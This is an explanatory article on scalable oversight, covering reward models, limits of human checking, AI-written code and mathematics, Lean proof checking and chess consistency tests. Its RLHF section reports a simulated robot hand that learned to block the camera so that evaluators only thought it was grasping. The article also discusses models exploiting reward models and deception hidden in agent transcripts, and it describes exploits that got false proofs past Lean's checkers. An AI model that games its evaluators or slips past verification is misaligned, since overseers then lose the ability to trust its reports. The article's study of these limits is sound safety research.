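# Overseeing AI on tasks humans cannot check, and rewarding truthful answers on tasks they can

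## What does it mean to oversee an AI system in training?

Scalable oversight is a part of AI safety research that seeks ways to supervise AI systems even when their outputs are too many, too long or too advanced for people to judge unaided. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude get much of their behaviour from a stage of training in which people, or programs standing in for them, score the chatbot's answers, and developers adjust it towards the answers that scored well. If the checker (the person or system that judges an output) cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, the model is trained on faulty scores. This can happen because checking takes too much time or money, or because the answer is beyond the checker's competence. One proposed remedy is to reward truthful answers on questions where somebody can establish the truth, in the hope that the model will also answer truthfully where nobody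 can.

### Training from human feedback

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, to predict what comes next. The resulting model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a model at this stage the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

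Much of that further training is based on a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, but people can recognise good behaviour. So the researchers showed people two video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. An answer typically took three to five seconds. Because a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than people could practically judge, the researchers trained a second network, called the reward model, to predict the viewers' choices and used its predictions as the reward. People then had to judge less than 1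 percent of what the system did.

The arithmetic is the same as in chess ratings. The reward model gives each output a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person will prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. An output that leads by 1 has about a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by 2 has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Since the formula uses only the gaps between scores, a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, as a prediction of which outputs these particular people would choose. Whether an output is true affects its score only to the extent that truth affected their choices.

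In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model on all the pairs.
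3. The model answered 31,000 prompts with no person looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm moved the model towards higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting far from the model of step 1.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments. If training pushes a model hard enough towards high scores, it will learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but the contractors would not.

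The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. The three steps became the standard training method for a while, but training has since grown more complicated. Lambert describes human feedback as one of several components, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. He reports that by 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of training.

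The training signal depends on the human judgement behind it, as an early robot experiment described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) shows. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and evaluators chose the clips in which it seemed to do so. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the evaluators saw the scene from only one angle and could not tell the difference. The algorithm did what it was built to do, which was to raise a score based on what the evaluators thought they saw. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let the evaluators estimate depth.

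This is different from ordinary disagreement or carelessness. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed on only about 73 percent of comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten. Such scattered errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. The evaluators of the robot hand all erred in the same direction because they saw it through the same camera, so adding more evaluators with that view would have reinforced the trick.

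### What a checker can look at

People can judge the process that led to an output, as well as the output itself. Two mistakes in a long calculation may cancel out and give the right answer, and rewarding only the answer then reinforces the mistakes. Some developers therefore train process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of reasoning. Checking steps can also help people who couldn't judge the conclusion alone, since each line of a proof may be easy to follow even when the theorem is surprising. But it takes many more judgements, and it requires steps that can be labelled right or wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for making autonomous AI systems reliable, finds that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and that the steps in open-ended work often have no such labels.

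Grading a single answer is also different from measuring how well a model does on average. Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks like summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. A team can get figures like these by carefully checking a sample of answers, and they are good grounds for choosing one model over the other. But a reader cannot use them to work out whether a particular summary contains something made up. Nor are they enough for the training described above, which needs a score for each answer to determine which ones to reinforce.

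### Two definitions of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems about accidents with AI. The problem arises when designers know what they want, or at least have a way of checking whether they got it, but it is "too expensive to do so frequently". For example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking everyone in the building whether they had lost anything, but it couldn't do this for every item it picks up. The designers might really want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but in each round of training they can only measure whether any dirt is visible. A robot could therefore score well in training by sweeping dirt under the rug, even though the user would be unhappy to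 find it there.

The remedies they suggest try to make good use of limited checking. In one, the robot sees its true reward in perhaps a tenth of the training rounds, learns which easily obtained signals predict it and under what conditions, and relies on those signals the rest of the time. In another, people supply facts about the system's decisions in aggregate (on average, every sentence contains at least one noun), and the algorithm works out what those facts imply for individual cases. These remedies all assume that the more demanding check gives the right result when someone does carry it out.

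Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, cite the 2016 paper for the term but define it differently, as the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Their example, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is a group of people without medical training who want good medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a great deal of outdated or false text. The group is not allowed to consult a doctor or a textbook, and reading the model's answers for hours would not teach them to tell sound advice from plausible nonsense.

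The word "scalable" thus came to cover growth in the system's ability as well as in the number of things to check. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) already argued that with sufficiently advanced systems the problem changes from one of human effort to one of safety, because people will no longer be able to tell whether the system is acting in their interest. A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as difficulties. The newer sense now dominates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as the study of how less capable systems might oversee more capable ones, and adds that the known techniques might not extend to superhuman systems.

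The older sense is still relevant. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything an expert could not understand. They also state that there is no documented case of a leading developer using the proposed scalable oversight protocols in production. Such use may exist, since, as Lambert points out, the developers of the most complex models do not publish the full details of their training. Still, the lack of documented cases means that most of the evidence on these methods comes from experiments, and little of it shows how well they work in training a commercial model.

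### Truthful and honest

The difference between truthfulness and honesty matters for AI systems. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and as honest if it believes everything it states. The paper calls a system "undeluded" if everything it believes is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful.

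A speaker can be honest without being truthful. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who tells the public something she believes but others in the company know to be false. They have in mind future AI systems built from many parts, where the part that produces statements may sincerely pass on a falsehood that originated elsewhere.

Testing whether a statement is truthful means comparing it with the world, while testing whether it is honest means comparing it with the speaker's beliefs. Nobody has a dependable way to read a language model's beliefs, if the word "belief" applies at all. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in InstructGPT, although they wanted it to be honest. Evans and colleagues give another argument for preferring truthfulness as a standard. If training rewards a system for saying something false and also penalises it for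 saying what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

No system gets everything right, so in practice "truthful" means a system mostly avoids stating falsehoods, especially those it should have recognised as likely to be false. Silence also has to count against a system in some way, because one that never says anything states no falsehoods. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure of an answer, the models tended to give true but uninformative replies.

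To reward truthfulness directly in training, someone needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer whether or not anyone knows it. Rewarding honesty does not require this in principle. If a checker had a way to read a model's beliefs, they could confirm that the model was saying what it believed, even on a question the checker could not answer.

### Generalisation

Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot may learn habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor. Training from human feedback relies on generalisation twice. The reward model has to extend a limited set of human judgements to outputs no person has seen, and the language model has to extend what it learned from the training prompts to whatever users type.

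Ouyang and colleagues found some encouraging signs on both counts. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of the unfamiliar group 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had learned from. The language model, InstructGPT, could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96 percent of its training data was in English and very little concerned programming.

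Both results are narrower than they may look. The first covers new judges of the same kind of material, not material that is harder to judge. In the second, GPT-3 could already do the tasks if a user worded the prompt carefully, so the tendency to follow instructions was most of what carried over. InstructGPT still made up facts and failed to notice when an instruction rested on a false premise.

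*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also considers what a model learns from its training. In the formal theory of scalable oversight, people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. Theorists have mostly asked how a person could certify that the AI's answer matches this function. The paper argues that they have neglected how to make sure the model learns that function in the first place, and not some other one.

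## Why do some AI outputs become infeasible for people to check?

The cost limit applies when someone could judge an output but lacks the time or money to do so. For example, a software engineer who could find the fault in a colleague's code in an afternoon may have forty other changes to approve by the end of the week. The competence limit applies to the people without medical training in Bowman and colleagues' example, who could not judge the model's advice reliably even with ample time.

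An organisation at the cost limit can pay its current checkers for more hours, but at the competence limit it needs better checkers, and there may be none. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) pointed out that researchers can still pay more expert people for better judgements, but that they will eventually run out of better people to hire.

### The number of checks and the quality of each

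Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is wrong. A checker examines k of them, picked at random, and on meeting an error recognises it with probability q. Each check then turns up an error with probability pq, and the chance that k checks turn up at least one is:

1 − (1 − pq)^k

If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, a checker who examines 100 outputs and never misses an error (q = 1) has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one error. A checker who recognises one error in ten (q = 0.1) has about a 10 percent chance, and would have to examine about 1,000 outputs to reach 63 percent. More money raises the number of outputs examined (k), but it may leave q unchanged, and if q is zero, the checker will find no errors however many outputs they examine.

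A checker has limited hours and can spend them on many quick checks or a few careful ones. When time is the only obstacle, q climbs towards 1 as the checker spends longer on each output, but k falls. When the checker lacks the necessary skill, q levels off at a low value however long they look. Much real work falls between these cases, so an extra hour or two of checking helps but an extra week doesn't.

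The formula treats all errors as equally easy to recognise, which they rarely are. If a checker always spots one kind of error and never another, more checks will find only the first kind. Training can make this worse by rewarding the errors that checkers miss. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 1 percent of outputs are bad, a checker who wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones will reject about five good outputs for every bad one in the set.

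A team that wants to stop checking a model's work altogether needs evidence that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends dividing 3 by the error rate the team can tolerate, and requiring that many clean audits on the same kind of task. For a tolerable rate of 1 percent, that means 300 audits, because a model that erred 1 percent of the time would pass 300 in a row only about 5 percent of the time. This assumes that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who recognises one error in ten would need about 3,000 clean audits for the same assurance, and one who recognises none would give any model a clean record.

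How hard a checker looks also affects q. *Counting the Bandages* describes a simulated office task in which reviewers, working from a prompt, checked drafts that might contain a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. Throughout the experiment, reviewers who looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure always corrected it. They were able to find the error, and missed it because they underestimated how much checking the drafts needed.

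### When is checking easier than producing?

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes a few seconds. For numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method lets ordinary computers find the factors in a reasonable time, but they can still do the multiplication instantly. The answer contains everything a checker needs, so the checker doesn't have to know how it was found or be able to find it.

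A formal proof has the same property. Its author writes out every step in a language with fixed rules, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said the model spent about 88 hours developing the solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it.

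Leike describes the idea that evaluation is easier than generation as a common theme of scalable oversight. He thinks it also holds for AI alignment research, though he gives no measurements and acknowledges that good alignment research is hard to define. But it may not hold for every task. A reviewer judging whether a research direction deserves a year's work needs some idea of what the alternatives would yield. A reviewer judging a company's plan to enter a new market has to think through how competitors might respond and what else the company could do with the money, which is most of the work of making the plan. An amateur judging a strong chess engine's move similarly has to work out the opponent's possible replies and the alternative moves.

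Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, sort fields by how their answers can be verified. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run a piece of code, or put an engineering design through a solver. For medical advice, a person or a model has to assess what the answer means. They class health care and large-scale engineering as hard to verify because both need expensive assessments by people or other models. They find that even in more structured fields, the programs that read and test answers can be fragile and slow. Tests of code also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

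Sometimes the outcome will show whether an AI's answer was right, but too late. Nobody can score a model in training this year on its forecast for 2040. Other outcomes are too harmful to wait for, such as Leike's example of an AI agent's actions hurting someone. A single outcome can also mislead, because luck can make a sound plan fail or a poor one succeed. A company would need many similar decisions, all with known outcomes, to tell good judgement from luck.

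Fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, raise a different problem. Leike gives the example of deciding which of two chatbot replies is better or less offensive. Competent people may disagree about this even after a long discussion. Because they don't agree on what counts as an error, there is no agreed value of p for the formula. Most readers can still recognise a terrible essay, and a model trained on their choices can learn to avoid writing one, but readers disagree more when comparing two good essays.

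### Code and agent transcripts

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that a colleague reads before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

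The company closed the gap mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent. Combined with the growth in volume, this implies that roughly nine times as many pull requests got no human review.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Meanwhile, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. People looked at more changes in total, so k went up, but they may have only glanced at those they approved without comment, which would lower q.

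He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same place than a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have been good enough to maintain quality, or the problems may not have shown up yet. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

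Time pressure can also reduce competence. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-generated code weakened developers' understanding of what they had built. Engineers who have no time to read the code may eventually know too little about it to review it well, even when they do have time.

AI agents that work on a programming task for hours leave long transcripts. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy gave a rough estimate that it could cost thousands of dollars to read one coding agent's transcript closely enough to find out whether it contains deception. At $1,000 each, reading 100 transcripts would cost $100,000. If 1 percent of transcripts were deceptive, readers who never missed anything would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one among those 100. Cundy assumes that people can detect lies with enough effort, so that cost is the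 only limit. If a transcript were full of techniques the readers did not understand, their competence would also limit what they could check.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of academic papers have treated clear prose as a quick signal of clear thinking, which did little harm as long as writing well took effort. Now one author with an AI system can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference's reviewers can read in a round of submissions. If good prose no longer separates sound work from unsound, reviewers have to examine the substance of every paper, and each review takes more work.

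On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, while experts usually take months or years to review a major result.

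About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 215 have no such proof. One mathematician spending a month on each would need about 18 years to check them.

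Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

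Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 percent, have been withdrawn, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has established how many have been checked closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean.

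A specialist looking at the right line can recognise a sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse), so finding one is largely a matter of time. Other manuscripts are harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. It may have been too advanced for him or just badly written, and someone who cannot follow a paper may be unable to tell which. When the same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the results, its answer described at least one of the prominent ones as a serious hallucination. A reader who cannot follow the proof then has conflicting answers from two AI systems and no quick way to decide between them.

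### What does a proof checker settle?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles took a year to repair with help from Richard Taylor. The published proof was 129 pages long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written out a proof in Lean in 11 days. That version has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone reading one line per second without a break would need five months to finish it.

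Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics for the project and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. Nobody has to read the whole proof, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks the steps. The argument is broken into millions of steps, each small enough to judge without expertise, and a computer can check that many. People who want to rely on the result still have to read the statement, check which axioms the proof uses, and trust the software.

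Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already working on a Lean proof of the theorem, tested Anthropic's version. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran a program called comparator on it, and it passed. Comparator starts from a statement that someone has written separately. According to Lean's documentation, it then replays the proof through the kernel and confirms that the proof establishes that statement. Comparator also rejects any proof that uses axioms outside a permitted list, according to Reservoir, a directory of Lean software.

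Lean can check a formal proof, but people have to check that the formal statement means what was intended. According to Lean's guidance, a check is meaningful only if it does. If someone mistakenly stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a proof of that case, which mathematicians have known how to prove since the seventeenth century. Such a mistake is easy to avoid when the theorem fits on one line, but a statement in current research may depend on dozens of definitions, each of which has to match what specialists mean by the term. Checking such a statement requires a person who knows the field.

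False intermediate statements are less dangerous. During the Fermat project, Claude agents reviewed one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and found several that were false. One had already passed a review when another agent found a counterexample. These errors waste effort, but they should not make the final theorem wrong, because a sound proof checker will not accept a proof of a false statement.

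People also need to check which axioms a proof uses. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that users can add their own axioms, including false ones, or skip a proof with a placeholder called "sorry". A simple command lists everything a proof assumes, and the list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm found two parts of Lean that gave different results when extracting the same piece of text. The firm used this contradiction to derive a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean marked as checked. But the list of axioms contained a fourth entry, which showed that the proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

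A bug in the kernel itself is more serious, because the list of axioms may look normal. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem. He had produced it with the help of AI, and it exploited such a bug. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug could also get a false proof past comparator, according to the release note from Lean (2026). A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda. Anthropic used both comparator and nanoda on its Fermat proof. Using several checkers makes an undetected error less likely but does not rule it out.

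A correct proof may also be less of an achievement than it seems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. The website listing the problems called them "open" because the mathematician who runs it did not know of a solution. Lean could have confirmed that the proofs were correct, but not that they were new. Anthropic reports that when Claude later produced a result about the Riemann zeta function, it had other agents download 54 papers to look for earlier versions. Two Anthropic mathematicians also studied how the result related to previous work, while Claude and another employee prepared a Lean proof.

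Buzzard says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the Fermat proof, and he was already 99.9 percent sure the theorem was true. He is more excited about what the same methods could do for papers that nobody has checked so thoroughly. He is also continuing his own project, which includes a document to help people explore the modern proof.

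## What can an amateur check about a chess engine's move?

For most chess positions, nobody has a proof that one move is better than another, so a proof checker would have nothing to check. Players rely instead on engines, which are programs that evaluate positions and choose moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that engines had clearly overtaken the best human players by 2005. An amateur looking at a strong engine's move is therefore at the competence limit, and chess ratings measure how far the amateur is behind the engine.

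### The size of the gap

A chess player scores 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. In the Elo rating system, the weaker player's expected score in a game depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09, and each further 400 points divides that score by roughly ten. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) puts most amateurs between 1000 and 2000 and notes that only about five people at a time are above 2800. An amateur rated 1200 is 2,400 points below an engine rated 3600 and can expect about one point in a million games. A grandmaster rated 2800 could expect about one point in a hundred games.

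A lead of 1 on a reward model's scale, which follows the same formula, corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points.

The figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has played the million games and engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines. But a low rating is still evidence of how well a person can check moves. A typical position has around thirty legal moves. Someone who could reliably tell the better of any two could compare all thirty, play the best one, and so play as well as the engine. An amateur who loses nearly every game evidently can't do this, at least not unaided and in the time a game allows.

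### What the amateur can settle

Some claims about a move need very little skill to check. Anyone who knows the rules can tell whether the move is legal.

An amateur can also check a short forced mate. When an engine reports mate in two, it means that White can make a move and then give checkmate whatever Black replies. The amateur confirms that the engine's answer to each reply is checkmate. If Black has 30 possible replies, there are 30 lines to check. At that rate, a mate in three could have 900 lines and a mate in five 810,000. But if White gives check on every move, Black may have only three legal replies each time, and the mate in five then has 81 lines, which a patient amateur could play through in an evening.

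Checks like these can catch a strong engine's mistakes. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position from one of its games against Stockfish, the best-known engine, in which Leela failed to recognise a forced mate in five. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced mate that Leela had not found after examining 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5 percent of its search on a different first move and 7.4 percent on the right one. The solution involves a sacrifice that looks bad until the whole mating line is visible. An amateur would be unlikely to find such a solution but could follow it on a board once somebody had written it out.

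For positions with few pieces, the amateur can look up the answer in a tablebase. This is a table that gives the result, with best play by both sides, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. A program builds it backwards:

1. It marks every position in which the player to move is in checkmate as a loss for that player.
2. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the program marks the current position as a win.
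3. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, it marks the current position as a loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

Tablebases make it possible to define an error exactly. Anderson and colleagues count a move as an error if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, for the player who makes it. An amateur can check this by looking up the positions before and after the move and comparing the results, without understanding either position. But a tablebase for seven pieces already takes more than a hundred terabytes, and a game starts with 32 pieces. For most positions, no person or engine can work out the result with certainty.

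Most of an engine's moves fall outside all of these checks. A quiet move, such as moving the king into the corner, captures nothing, gives no check and makes no immediate threat. Its benefit may appear twenty moves later, or only if the opponent chooses a particular plan. The amateur can confirm that the move is legal and doesn't lose a piece at once, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

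The engine's evaluation doesn't settle the matter either. An engine might rate one move 30 centipawns above another (engines usually measure advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn). As Anderson and colleagues point out, both moves may still lead to the same result with best play, and then neither is an error by their definition. A player might still prefer the one that sets a human opponent harder problems. So the quiet move either preserves the result or doesn't, but nobody knows which, and the player may care about more than the result.

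Extra time would help the amateur much more with the mate in five than with the quiet move. Anderson and colleagues have some indirect evidence from amateur games in which each player had three minutes. In positions that a tablebase covers, the error rate barely fell once players had more than about ten seconds left, and extra time helped stronger players more than weaker ones. These players were choosing moves rather than checking an engine's, and none had an hour to think, but the pattern fits a competence limit.

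### Results test the player

An amateur can always watch the engine play and see who wins. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, call this end-to-end evaluation and contrast it with evaluating individual moves. People can easily tell who won a chess game, but they can't easily evaluate a single move.

Even end-to-end evaluation can take dozens of games. A player who is 100 points stronger than the opponent has an expected score of 0.64 per game. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the average score over n games has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.5/√n. After about fifty games, the expected lead of 0.14 over an even score equals two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real. The stronger player will still miss that threshold in about half of fifty-game matches. Draws reduce the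 random error, so a match with many draws would need fewer games.

Testing a single move this way is far harder. If one move raises the expected score by 0.01 compared with another, someone would have to play about 20,000 games from each resulting position to detect the difference at two standard errors. The players would also have to be strong enough to exploit the difference, because games between amateurs would show which position suits amateurs.

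A good record doesn't guarantee good moves in every position. Anderson and colleagues found a few common endgame positions in which higher-rated amateurs made errors more often than lower-rated ones. The position also mattered more than the player's skill. Players rated around 2700 made errors more often in positions where nine in ten legal moves were errors than players rated around 1200 did in positions where three in ten were.

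Equal results can also come from very different moves. Programmers can weaken Stockfish to an amateur's level by limiting how far it looks ahead. It may then lose as often as an amateur does, but it makes different mistakes. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well such versions predicted human players' moves, the strongest versions did best for players at almost every level, including weak ones.

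### Checking answers against each other

An amateur who cannot judge either of two answers may still see that they can't both be right. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecasting model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50 percent. The model must then give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one forecast is wrong, although the amateur doesn't know which.

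In general, a checker can find errors without knowing any of the correct answers if the questions are related in a way that guarantees a relation between their correct answers. For example, two equivalent positions must have the same value. If the model's answers break the guaranteed relation, at least one of them is wrong. The checker must be able to verify both how the questions are related and whether the answers have the required relation.

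Fluri and colleagues used four such checks on chess engines:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who should win, so the evaluation should stay the same.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, the direction of the board doesn't matter. Rotating or reflecting the position should leave its value unchanged.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black exchange their set-ups and the turn to move passes to the other side, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
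- **Recommended moves.** An engine's evaluation already assumes good play, so it should hardly change when somebody plays the engine's own best move.

They tested Leela on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. For the board transformations, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns, because pawnless positions are rare in real games. Leela examined 400 continuations for each evaluation, enough to play at a superhuman level. It scores a position from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win). The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

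| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but a difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero because White could force mate. An amateur who didn't understand the position could still see that the two estimates were incompatible.

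Leela failed less often when it searched more. Without looking ahead, its evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 after its own recommended move in 11.2 percent of cases. This fell to 0.2 percent at the standard setting and 0.03 percent with eight times as much search. Looking for failures deliberately can also uncover more of them than random sampling does. In the board transformation test, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the positions that produced the largest discrepancies. It found up to nine times as many of the worst failures as random sampling did.

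Two engines of equal playing strength differed in consistency. The researchers adjusted two versions of Stockfish until each scored about half the points against the standard Leela. One version evaluated positions with a neural network and the other with rules that human experts devised. On three of the four checks, the neural network version produced differences above 0.25 about three times as often. The rule-based version needed about fifty times as much search to reach the same strength, which may be why it was more consistent.

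A violation proves an error because, under the rules of chess, the two answers cannot both be right. The recommended-move check allows a little drift, so only large changes count as violations. Passing the checks does not prove that the engine's answers are correct. An engine that called every position a draw would pass all four perfectly and be useless. An engine that overvalued knights equally for both sides would also pass, provided it did so before and after every move. Fluri and colleagues likewise say that nobody should trust future models absolutely just because they pass simple checks.

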